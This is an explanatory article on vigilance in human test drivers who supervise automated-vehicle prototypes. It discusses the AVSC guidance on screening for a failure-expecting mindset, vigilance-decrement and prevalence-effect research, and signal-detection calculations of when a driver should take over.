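# Vigilance in supervisors of highly reliable automation, and screening test drivers for a mindset that expects failure

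## The test driver's job and the requirement to expect failure

People who supervise automation watch a machine perform a task and step in when it fails. Pilots do this with an autopilot, and workers in other industries do it with other automated processes. An old problem with this work is that people tend to watch a machine less well as it fails less often, which weakens the last human safeguard against the dangerous failures that remain.

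The test driver of a self-driving vehicle is the clearest case. Companies that test prototypes on public roads put a trained person behind the wheel to catch the vehicle's mistakes, and each improvement in the software leaves that person less to catch. Several of these companies develop shared guidance through the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program. In a November 2019 best practice, AVSC advised companies to hire test drivers who expect the vehicle to fail, and to identify them through interviews and questionnaires (AVSC, 2019).

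### Automated driving and the person who supervises it

The vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle and aerospace industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does moment to moment in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning maneuvers and signaling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

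The taxonomy has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, a human does part of the driving and supervises the system that does the rest. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, though at Level 3 it may prompt a person to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe state itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lamps. It does this if something breaks or if the car is about to leave the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the maker designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds or weather. A Level 5 system does the same but is not limited to such conditions, and can drive on any road where a typically skilled human reasonably could.

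By these definitions, the occupant of a Level 4 car is a passenger and may fall asleep. A Level 4 prototype still carries a test driver because the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, and the prototype may not do that reliably yet. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively verify a level, and a prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes. The level therefore doesn't indicate how often the prototype fails today.

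SAE International calls the test driver a fallback test driver, while companies also use safety driver or safety operator. An in-vehicle fallback test driver is specially trained to supervise prototypes in traffic and can respond safely to unexpected behavior with the brake, accelerator, steering wheel and gear selector. A test driver who takes over becomes an ordinary driver. According to AVSC, the test driver's only responsibility is the safe operation of the vehicle while the automated driving system is driving. AVSC divides this responsibility into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one.

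Controlling the vehicle draws on skills that good drivers already have, and an instructor can check them on a closed course. Anticipating a failure has no close counterpart in conventional driving. Someone who is steering gets constant feedback, since a few seconds of inattention make the car drift in its lane. When the system is steering, a test driver can look away for a minute, almost always without consequence, and so gets little feedback that would correct inattention.

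*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation turns operators from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail, and how the few interventions that remain are critically important. In Britain, TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs Project Endeavour Main Report* describes the safety driver's role as continually monitoring the vehicle's surroundings and the devices that show what the vehicle is doing.

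After hours of this, the driver may have seconds to act. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 meters every second. If a driver needs two seconds to realize that the system has not responded to a pedestrian and one more to reach the brake, the car has traveled more than 50 meters before it begins to slow. The judgment is also hard because a system that is about to brake late looks, for a moment, just like one that will not brake at all. The driver cannot count on an alarm either. Engineers design a Level 3 system to request help in good time, but a prototype may fail by not detecting that anything is wrong.

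### Vigilance, complacency and two rates

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. Ficarella and colleagues similarly define it as staying alert and sustaining attention over time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper on pilots and other operators, adds that the events in a monitoring task are unpredictable as well as rare, so the task demands constant attention. A test driver cannot save effort for dangerous moments, because nobody knows when they will come.

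Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risks require, typically after it has worked well. Researchers' definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, finds that they generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs badly as a result. The person may miss a failure, take the wrong action or act too late. Both experts and novices show complacency.

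The third element does not fit road testing well. Read strictly, it would mean that a driver who ignores the road through an uneventful shift has not been complacent, because no failure occurred. Nearly all shifts in a mature test program are uneventful. For supervising test drivers, it makes more sense to count neglected checking as complacency, whether or not it had consequences.

Complacency and loss of vigilance can occur separately. A complacent driver may be well rested but glance at a phone because the car has handled the same junction two hundred times. A driver who thoroughly distrusts the car may still lose vigilance late in a shift and look straight at a hazard without registering it. Hiring people who expect failure bears most directly on complacency. Whether it also helps them stay alert is an empirical question.

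The resulting risk depends on two rates. The failure rate is how often, per mile, hour or trip, the automation would do something dangerous if no human intervened. The missed-failure rate is the share of those failures that the supervisor does not correct in time. Multiplying the two gives the rate of uncorrected failures. In a hypothetical example, if a prototype has one dangerous failure every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 50, one failure goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses these two rates to set out how a company could argue that its road testing is safe.

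Koopman and Osyk warn against treating the car's failure rate and the driver's missed-failure rate as independent and working on each separately. People's ability to supervise changes nonlinearly with the failure rate, and supervision becomes harder as the technology matures. AVSC's advice on whom to hire is based on the same concern.

### The mindset clause

AVSC belongs to SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International. AVSC's 2019 document covers how companies should select, train and oversee the test drivers in their prototypes. It appeared the year after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The acknowledgments name Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving division.

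In the "Mindset" paragraph of the document's Section 4.1, which covers selection, AVSC recommends that companies evaluate candidates "through a series of interviews and questionnaires" to make sure they have a safety mindset. The evaluation covers demeanor, motivation, communication skills and affinity for technology. A suitable candidate is interested in new technology but "not naively confident" that it will work well and reliably, especially early in testing. AVSC concludes that the right mindset is one that "should expect and anticipate failure during testing".

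AVSC's reason is that test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and failures become rarer, and that repeated success during testing does not reduce the need for vigilance. AVSC repeats this reasoning later in the document when it recommends limiting working hours and monitoring drivers with cameras or sensors.

AVSC's reason describes the job accurately, but it does not quite support screening for drivers who expect failure. The reason concerns how long a person can keep watching, while the screening selects for what a person believes about the vehicle. A candidate can sincerely expect the car to fail and still tire as quickly as everyone else. AVSC gives no argument that this belief helps a person keep watching for longer. It may, since a person who thinks a failure is likely has more cause to look for one, but this needs evidence.

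AVSC warns against naive confidence especially in the early stages of testing, which is also odd timing. A prototype may need correcting often then, and a few days of grabbing the wheel will teach most people not to trust it. AVSC itself says that the job demands more vigilance later, as failures become rare. The attitude that a company assesses at the job interview therefore matters most after the driver has watched the system succeed for months and has good reason to abandon that attitude.

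A smaller problem is that people with an affinity for technology may also be the most inclined to believe that the car won't fail. Some interest in the subject is plainly useful, because a test driver has to learn the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of sensor, follow software updates and describe faults to engineers. AVSC wants drivers who have the interest but not the belief, and leaves it to each company to tell the two apart.

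Alongside the mindset evaluation, AVSC asks for three years of licensed driving, no serious moving violation in the past three years, a pass in a basic driving assessment, a drug test for at least five classes of substance, and a criminal background check covering at least three years. Most of these depend on a record or a laboratory result, so two companies should usually reach the same decision about the same applicant.

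AVSC recommends screening test drivers for a mindset that expects failure, but it names no questionnaire, gives no sample question, and sets no scoring rule or pass mark. It also cites no evidence that any interview or questionnaire predicts how well a person will supervise an automated vehicle. One company could use a carefully tested assessment and another an informal conversation, and both could truthfully claim to have followed the recommendation.

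Appendix A, a checklist version of the document, reduces the paragraph to one line: candidates have a safety mindset "with appropriate demeanor, motivation, communication skills, and affinity for technology". This line omits the interviews, the questionnaires, and the expectation of failure. A company using only the checklist could mark this item as met for a candidate who is personable and enthusiastic about technology but trusts the car completely.

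Some of this vagueness is deliberate. AVSC describes its criteria as a baseline and wants developers to tailor their programs to their own technology. Its guidance on training is much more concrete and includes closed-course exercises in which instructors introduce faults for the driver to handle. AVSC also recommends that companies review, at least once a year, how they qualify drivers. The review covers whether the tests at the end of training match what the training should teach, but it does not include comparing candidates' interview results with their later performance on the road, which is how a company would find out whether its mindset evaluation works.

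The vagueness is a problem for regulators too. AVSC suggests that states use the document to write questions for companies that want to test on their roads. An official can compare a company's answer about driving records with a stated threshold, but the document sets no threshold for mindset.

### Standing of the guidance

Use of the best practice is "entirely voluntary", according to its opening notice, and the user is solely responsible for deciding whether it suits a given purpose. Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019) reported that all members of the consortium, the handful of companies behind the document, would support it in their own safety operations.

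In December 2020, SAE International revised J3018, its guidance on road testing, and incorporated content from the AVSC best practice. The original 2015 version had largely ignored backup drivers, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, a trade report on an earlier revision in 2019. According to the same report, the 2019 revision recognized that early prototypes, which need frequent intervention, call for different skills from more advanced ones. The 2020 revision, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, also changed the document from an Information Report to a Recommended Practice, which is more formal but still voluntary.

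SAE International sells the text of J3018, and the public description does not show whether the mindset paragraph was carried over unchanged. That description covers driver training and the conduct of road tests but does not mention selection. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a blog post recommending the standard to transport departments, lists its main topics as training, workload, choice of routes, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring, debriefing and incident response. Screening for attitude is not on the list. The post also calls the standard "a bit light" on measuring whether the safety driver reduces risk, and says it implicitly assumes that training will be enough.

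A newer document, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (J3300/3, issued July 20, 2026), sets out how certified examiners test individual drivers' skill and award an endorsement at one of several levels. Drivers can use the endorsement to show their qualifications, and companies can use it in recruiting. It adds to J3300, a general certificate for professional drivers. J3300 covers foundational skills such as cornering, accelerating and braking, according to DVIDS's *Standardized professional driver certification a reality thanks in part to ATC engineer*.

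The public scope of J3300/3 refers to skill throughout and does not mention vigilance, attention or attitude. SAE International offers only a short description of the 17-page document for free, so the examination may include a test of attention that the description leaves out. A company can now ask for a recognized certificate of a test driver's skill, but it still has to devise its own test of whether the driver expects failure.

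## How attention falls during a long watch

Whether an expectation of failure helps a driver keep watching depends on what deteriorates during a long watch. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, first using very simple displays and more recently by having people supervise simulated cars.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, treats his experiments as the start of systematic laboratory research on vigilance.

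In 1948, Mackworth described his Clock Test, which reduced the radar observer's job to little more than waiting. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move in single steps around a clock-like dial and had to report an occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more gradually until the end. The decline seemed to come just from having to keep looking for something infrequent. Many later experiments, with sounds as well as lights, reproduced this decline, which is called the vigilance decrement.

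Later research found that people miss more signals when the signals are faint or brief, or when their time or place is unpredictable. In most vigilance tasks, the observer inspects a stream of harmless events, such as the pointer's single steps. A faster stream lowers detection and tends to steepen the decline, even when the share of events that are real signals stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, because the observer cannot rest between events. These findings suggest that supervising a car on a city street is demanding. Each pedestrian, junction and parked van that the car handles correctly is one more harmless event for the test driver to inspect, and these events arrive at irregular intervals.

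### Sensitivity and willingness to respond

The detection rate can fall because the observer has become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or because they see the difference as well as before but want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe it as one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance.

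The theory assumes that every event leaves an impression of some strength. Real signals leave stronger impressions on average than harmless events do, but both vary and the two ranges overlap. The observer responds whenever an impression exceeds some threshold. A response to a real signal is a hit, and a response to a harmless event is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two average impressions. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both kinds of impression follow normal curves of equal width, the formulas are:

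d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to respond.

Suppose that early in a drive a test driver reacts to 90% of real failures and 5% of harmless events. The z values are 1.282 and −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. Later in the drive, hits have fallen to 70% and false alarms to 1%. The z values are now 0.524 and −2.326, so d′ is 2.85 and c is 0.90. The driver now misses three times as many failures, mainly because they have become much more reluctant to respond. They can still tell a failure from a harmless event almost as well as before.

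According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, an observer's criterion for responding depends on their goals, their expectations about the signals, and the consequences they anticipate from right and wrong responses. A driver who thinks a failure is likely should therefore intervene on less evidence, which is the clearest way a failure-expecting mindset could reduce misses. The mindset would also cause more needless interventions, and it would not make ambiguous situations easier to interpret.

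In many of the experiments the chapter reviews, the vigilance decrement was mostly a shift in criterion, perhaps because participants gradually learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity itself seemed to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals were hard to tell apart from harmless events, events came quickly, or participants had to hold information in memory.

The observer may also not be attending at all for part of the time. The formulas have no term for such lapses, which can distort both measures. Suppose the driver in the example keeps the original sensitivity and criterion but is not attending during 22% of events. Hits fall to about 70% and false alarms to 3.9%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.29 and a c of 0.62, as though the driver had become less perceptive and more reluctant to respond.

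Newer experiments get around this by varying the strength of the signals, since an inattentive person misses even the obvious ones. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses by the end of the task. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on their work, reanalyzed data from 553 people on a different task and attributed the decline to changes in the criterion and lapse rate. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a test in which 356 people judged the gap between two small marks on a noisy background 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against one, along with a higher criterion and more lapses. They attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a misspecified statistical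 model.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed this in 2016, arguing that the standard sensitivity measures do not suit modern vigilance tasks. Fraulini and colleagues, in *A Critical Examination Of The Research And Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that the three had misinterpreted earlier research and relied on an atypical task. Still, the larger recent samples favor a mixture of reluctance and lapses, at least in simple visual tasks. An expectation of failure bears more obviously on reluctance than on lapses, because a driver whose mind is elsewhere is not weighing evidence.

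### Drivers who supervise automation

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. The participants' detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, although the car did all the driving.

The same team then tested 60 licensed drivers, most of them students. The car traveled at 60 miles per hour along a straight rural road in fog. Other cars stood at the intersections, and about one in twenty stuck out 38 centimeters into the lane, a hazard the automation supposedly could not detect. Participants pressed a button when they saw a car sticking out. The researchers varied whether a car appeared every two seconds or every four, and whether participants could predict which side it would be on.

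Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that participants detected at best close to 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes. Accuracy then fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive, depending on the version of the task (6 to 20 percent in the published paper). Most of the drop came between the first and second ten minutes, and detection did not fall significantly after that. Participants became less sensitive to hazards and more reluctant to respond. Part of the reluctance may come from the study's design, because hazards were about twice as common in the practice drive and participants had to adjust to the lower rate.

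A later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues compared 40 minutes of manual driving with 40 minutes of supervising automation. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell in both conditions, but sensitivity fell only among the people supervising.

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, showed 117 students a 45-minute video of an automated drive. A car passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centerline. Participants had five seconds to press the space bar each time one did. They caught 98.7% of these hazards in the first quarter of the task and 93.8% in the last, so the share they missed rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. If the car's failure rate stayed the same, a driver who declined in this way would make testing nearly five times as dangerous within an hour. Response times rose by only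 86 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 miles per hour travels about a meter and a half.

Scanlon and colleagues found no such decline. They had 28 people complete two one-hour night drives in a simulator, one manual and one automated, while watching for badly parked cars. Accuracy was about 99% in both, and response times showed no overall change with time. But participants' eyes were more closed during the automated drive than the manual one, and increasingly so as the hour went on. Scalp electrodes also picked up more alpha activity, a brain rhythm that tends to increase with mental fatigue.

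The most likely reason for the difference is how long the hazard stayed visible. A badly parked car was in view for 3.5 seconds in Scanlon and colleagues' simulator, but for only about a third of a second in Greenlee and colleagues' foggy drive. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that signals become easier to detect as they last longer, up to about four seconds. Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, also found no effect of time on responses when 20 people supervised a highway drive for 42.5 minutes.

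So a tired test driver may still respond well to a failure that is obvious for several seconds, such as a car slowly drifting out of its lane. Brief or ambiguous failures are more worrying, such as when the car is late to brake and may not brake at all.

Two other recent simulator studies compared supervising with driving but did not test how people change over time. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), most people acted early on hazards when they drove but tended to wait and react when they supervised. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia where supervising drivers recognized hazards more slowly and overestimated how ready they were to respond. Some of the disadvantage of supervising may therefore exist from the start, and drivers may judge it poorly.

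### Explanations of the decline

The oldest dispute about why attention falls is whether watching gives people too much to do or too little. The resource account holds that sustained attention uses up a limited mental supply faster than it recovers, so harder tasks should produce a steeper decline and extra work should make matters worse. The underload account holds that monotony lowers arousal and lets the mind wander, so extra work should help if it is engaging.

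People report high workload and stress after a vigil, which is evidence for the resource account. An experiment by Fisk and Schneider is also consistent with it. After several hundred practice trials made detecting a signal automatic, participants' detection held steady throughout the session, while performance on tasks that still took effort declined. Similar training might help test drivers keep detecting familiar failures, but a prototype can also fail in ways that nobody has practiced.

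Other results are harder to explain by a draining supply of attention. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal, as the resource account predicts. But when Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, they found little or no decline, although participants missed signals throughout. Greenlee and colleagues' experiment with 60 drivers was meant to settle the question for driving. Drivers did detect less overall when cars were more frequent and less predictable, and the team concluded that overload was to blame. The decline was also steepest in the hardest version of the task and shallowest in the easiest, but these differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 15 people in each group. The experiment therefore shows that people perform worse when monitoring is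 harder, but not that their performance declines faster.

Underload explains some findings more easily. Mackworth found that amphetamines, which raise arousal, temporarily improved performance on the clock, and later researchers found that heart rate and breathing slowed as detection fell. Mind-wandering would also produce lapses. In one variant of the account, people keep the same mental capacity throughout but gradually lose control over where they direct it. Underload has difficulty explaining why Greenlee and colleagues' participants rated monitoring as mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating.

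Mishler and Chen tested the underload and overload accounts. One group only watched for hazards. A second also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55, which required looking around. If underload alone explained the decline, both kinds of question should have helped, especially the road questions, whereas if overload alone did, both should have hurt.

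The general knowledge group caught 98.0% of hazards, against 94.5% in each of the other groups. Neither account predicts this. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes operate, and that the road questions made people more alert but also occupied their eyes, which the main task needed. Their explanation relies on a refinement of the resource account, described by Wang and Pinto, in which vision and hearing draw on separate resources. It is plausible, but it was fitted to the result afterward. The general knowledge group's responses also still slowed, and its detection still fell early in the drive.

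Another kind of explanation is that observers shift their effort toward things they would rather do. Attention spent on a dull screen is not available for conversation, a phone or a pleasant train of thought, and these alternatives seem more appealing by comparison as a watch continues without result. If this explanation is right, the decline should be smaller when detection is better rewarded and larger when a tempting alternative is within reach. It should also reverse quickly when the task changes, because the observer's capacity for attention has not been depleted.

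Mackworth's finding that feedback improved performance fits this account well, since knowing their results gives people more reason to make an effort but should not restore a depleted supply of attention. The radar observers are harder to explain, because their performance declined even though missing a submarine could lead to deaths. Detection also fell in Greenlee and colleagues' experiment with 60 drivers, after the researchers took away participants' phones and watches. Defenders can reply that people can always daydream, but if any stray thought counts as a tempting alternative, the account becomes difficult to disprove.

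Hiring for AVSC's mindset should help if drivers' effort depends on how worthwhile they think it is, but not if their attention simply runs out. The evidence supports parts of both accounts, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

### Laboratory watches and real jobs

Critics have long objected that the decrement is a product of the laboratory, where participants have no stake in the outcome, the displays are bare and the signals are unnatural. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared experiments on driving vigilance with the classic tasks and found little overlap, so results from one may not carry over to the other. When Szalma and colleagues used a more realistic display, in which the observer's viewpoint moved through a three-dimensional scene, detection did not decline. Even the simulated drives differ from road testing. In the experiment with 60 drivers, a hazard appeared on average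 every 38 or 75 seconds, whereas a test driver in a mature program may wait weeks for a dangerous failure.

Mackworth built his clock to study a failure that the Royal Air Force had already seen on patrol. Hemmerich and colleagues (2025), in a review of research on the vigilance decrement, also link lost vigilance to missed threats at security checkpoints and to medical errors. Such errors also have other causes, such as bad equipment and long hours, so they don't by themselves show that performance fell during a watch.

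Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. They had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads, both manually and with automation controlling steering and speed. Performance on an added detection task fell over eight periods, and it fell more when the automation was on. This only partly answers the claim that real traffic is interesting enough to keep supervisors alert, because the researchers timed responses to the added task and did not count how many of the car's failures drivers missed.

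How far a working test driver's attention falls therefore remains uncertain. The simulator figures come mostly from students watching for a single kind of hazard, and trained drivers on a varied route might do better. But test drivers also have to stay alert for much longer, with far fewer hazards, and the next failure may be one they have never seen.

### How soon it begins and what rest restores

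In most laboratory tasks, the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Under especially demanding conditions, it can begin within the first few minutes. Detection followed much the same course in the simulated drives. It had already dropped in the second ten minutes of Greenlee and colleagues' foggy drive, and it reached its lowest point in the third quarter of Mishler and Chen's video.

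How soon drivers become sleepy depends on how rested they are. Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which half of the sleep-deprived people in an automated car were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes. Sleep-deprived people who drove themselves took 45 to 50 minutes to become as tired. Well-rested people in the automated car reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while those who drove themselves showed almost none in an hour.

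Attention can recover quickly after even a brief break. Mackworth found that people did better on his clock test when they worked in shorter spells and took breaks. This quick recovery is further evidence against the idea that attention is a supply that drains and slowly refills. Breaks could help test drivers too, but attention starts to decline so early that a driver who takes a break every two hours may spend most of each spell on the road after the decline has levelled off. A break also does not replace missing sleep, so breaks timed for a rested driver may come too late for one who slept badly.

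## How rare failures and repeated success weaken monitoring

Even a well-rested driver in the first minutes of a shift can miss a failure because of their experience on earlier shifts. As automation becomes more reliable, failures become rare, and people demand more evidence before they react to rare events. People also come to trust automation that repeatedly succeeds, so they check it less.

An experiment with airport security screeners shows that rarity and time on task have different effects. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, had 71 professional screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage for an hour on each of two days, several weeks apart. On one day half of the bags contained a gun, a knife or an explosive device, and on the other only one in eight. The screeners did not become worse at telling dangerous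 bags from harmless ones during either hour. But over the first 20 minutes they became more willing to report a threat on the day when threats were common, and less willing on the day when threats were rare. After that, their readiness to report threats stayed roughly the same. Tiredness cannot explain both changes, because the screeners worked for the same length of time on both days.

Buser told the screeners beforehand how common threats would be, but they adjusted fully only after experiencing that frequency themselves. If test drivers learn the same way, their first few shifts will shape their expectations more than a briefing on how often a prototype fails will.

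### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. Observers missed 7% of the tools at the highest rate and 30% at the lowest. When tools were rarer, they also decided faster that a picture contained none. At the lowest rate, each of 12 observers searched 2,000 pictures to encounter about 20 tools, which helps explain why few laboratories study anything rarer. In a 2007 follow-up with realistic X-ray images of luggage, observers missed 20% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 46% at a prevalence of 2%.

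In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, observers needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that journals have published the more striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

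Most of the pooled experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Some evidence about much rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by a similar number of percentage points. Players had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

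The players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared, not just to how often they found anything illegal. A prototype may brake too hard several times a day but fail to detect a pedestrian only once a year. Its driver would then get regular practice at correcting the car, but almost none at responding to a missed pedestrian, the most important failure.

Professional searchers show the prevalence effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested recently trained security officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were plentiful. The officers were better at detecting them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over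 to the fifth.

Radiologists have shown the effect in their ordinary work. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to a hospital's routine screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine screening than in the later session. Low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since they had more reason to be careful in the clinic than in the test. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far they shift their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target.

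Both groups were experienced at the task, but they still learned how rare the targets were. A company should therefore not assume that experience protects a test driver from the prevalence effect. Experience may even strengthen the effect if the driver has mostly seen the car handle situations correctly.

### What rarity changes in the observer

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. According to the leading account, when targets are rare, people require stronger evidence before they identify something as a target, and they give up each search sooner. Giving up early has no exact counterpart in supervising a car, because the driver watches a continuous scene instead of searching separate pictures. In moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how strongly something must register before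 the observer responds, not to early quitting.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead concluded, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. They tested 60 people, who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, hiring people who expect failure will prevent fewer of these misses, because expecting failure mainly counters reluctance to respond.

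It is also uncertain whether results from still pictures apply to continuous watching. Paavola and Moore, in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*, point out that the standard experiments show separate displays for about two seconds each, while a lifeguard watches a changing scene without a break. Driving is closer to the lifeguard's job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites two studies in which drivers noticed road hazards less often when the hazards were rare, and describes the effect as stubborn. One of those studies, by Song and Wolfe, used moving road scenes, but according to Caruso and colleagues, its observers became more reluctant to report rare hazards only when the experimenters told them whether their answers were right.

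The wider literature also suggests that feedback strengthens the effect. In the pooled experiments, observers who were told after each picture whether they were right shifted their criterion about one standard deviation further than those who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people that targets are scarce. Without that confirmation, people may wonder whether they are missing something, and in some classification tasks they start accepting weaker examples as targets.

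When a test driver leaves the car alone and it passes a cyclist safely, the driver learns within seconds that this was the right choice. A driver who takes over cannot see what the car would have done, and so rarely learns whether the takeover was necessary. Uneventful miles therefore resemble the laboratory condition that produces the most reluctance to take over. A company could simulate what the car would have done and tell the driver the result, but drivers who often hear that a takeover was unnecessary might become even more reluctant.

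### The best threshold for a rare failure

Reluctance to react to rare events is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a driver has to judge whether the car is failing in a particular situation. Taking over when the car would have coped incurs the cost of a false alarm, and leaving it alone when it is failing incurs the cost of a miss. Signal detection theory compares how likely the driver's impression would be in a real failure with how likely it would be in a harmless event. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the driver should take over whenever that likelihood ratio exceeds:

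β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of events that are real failures, and correct responses have zero cost. The formula for β comes from setting the expected cost of taking over equal to that of leaving the car alone. The first is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the event is harmless, and the second is the cost of a miss multiplied by the chance that the event is a failure.

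If impressions from failures and harmless events follow normal curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. The hit and false-alarm rates are then:

hits = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β / d′)

Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. The table applies these formulas to a perceptive driver with a d′ of 3.

| Share of events that are failures | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β | Best hit rate | Resulting false-alarm rate |
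|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 101 | 48% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 51% |

When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and one event in 100 is a failure, the driver's best policy catches 93% of failures. If failures become 100 times rarer and nothing else changes, the best policy catches only 48%, even though the driver sees just as well and tries just as hard. Keeping the old threshold for taking over would mean about 720 needless takeovers for every failure caught, compared with about 25 under the new, higher threshold.

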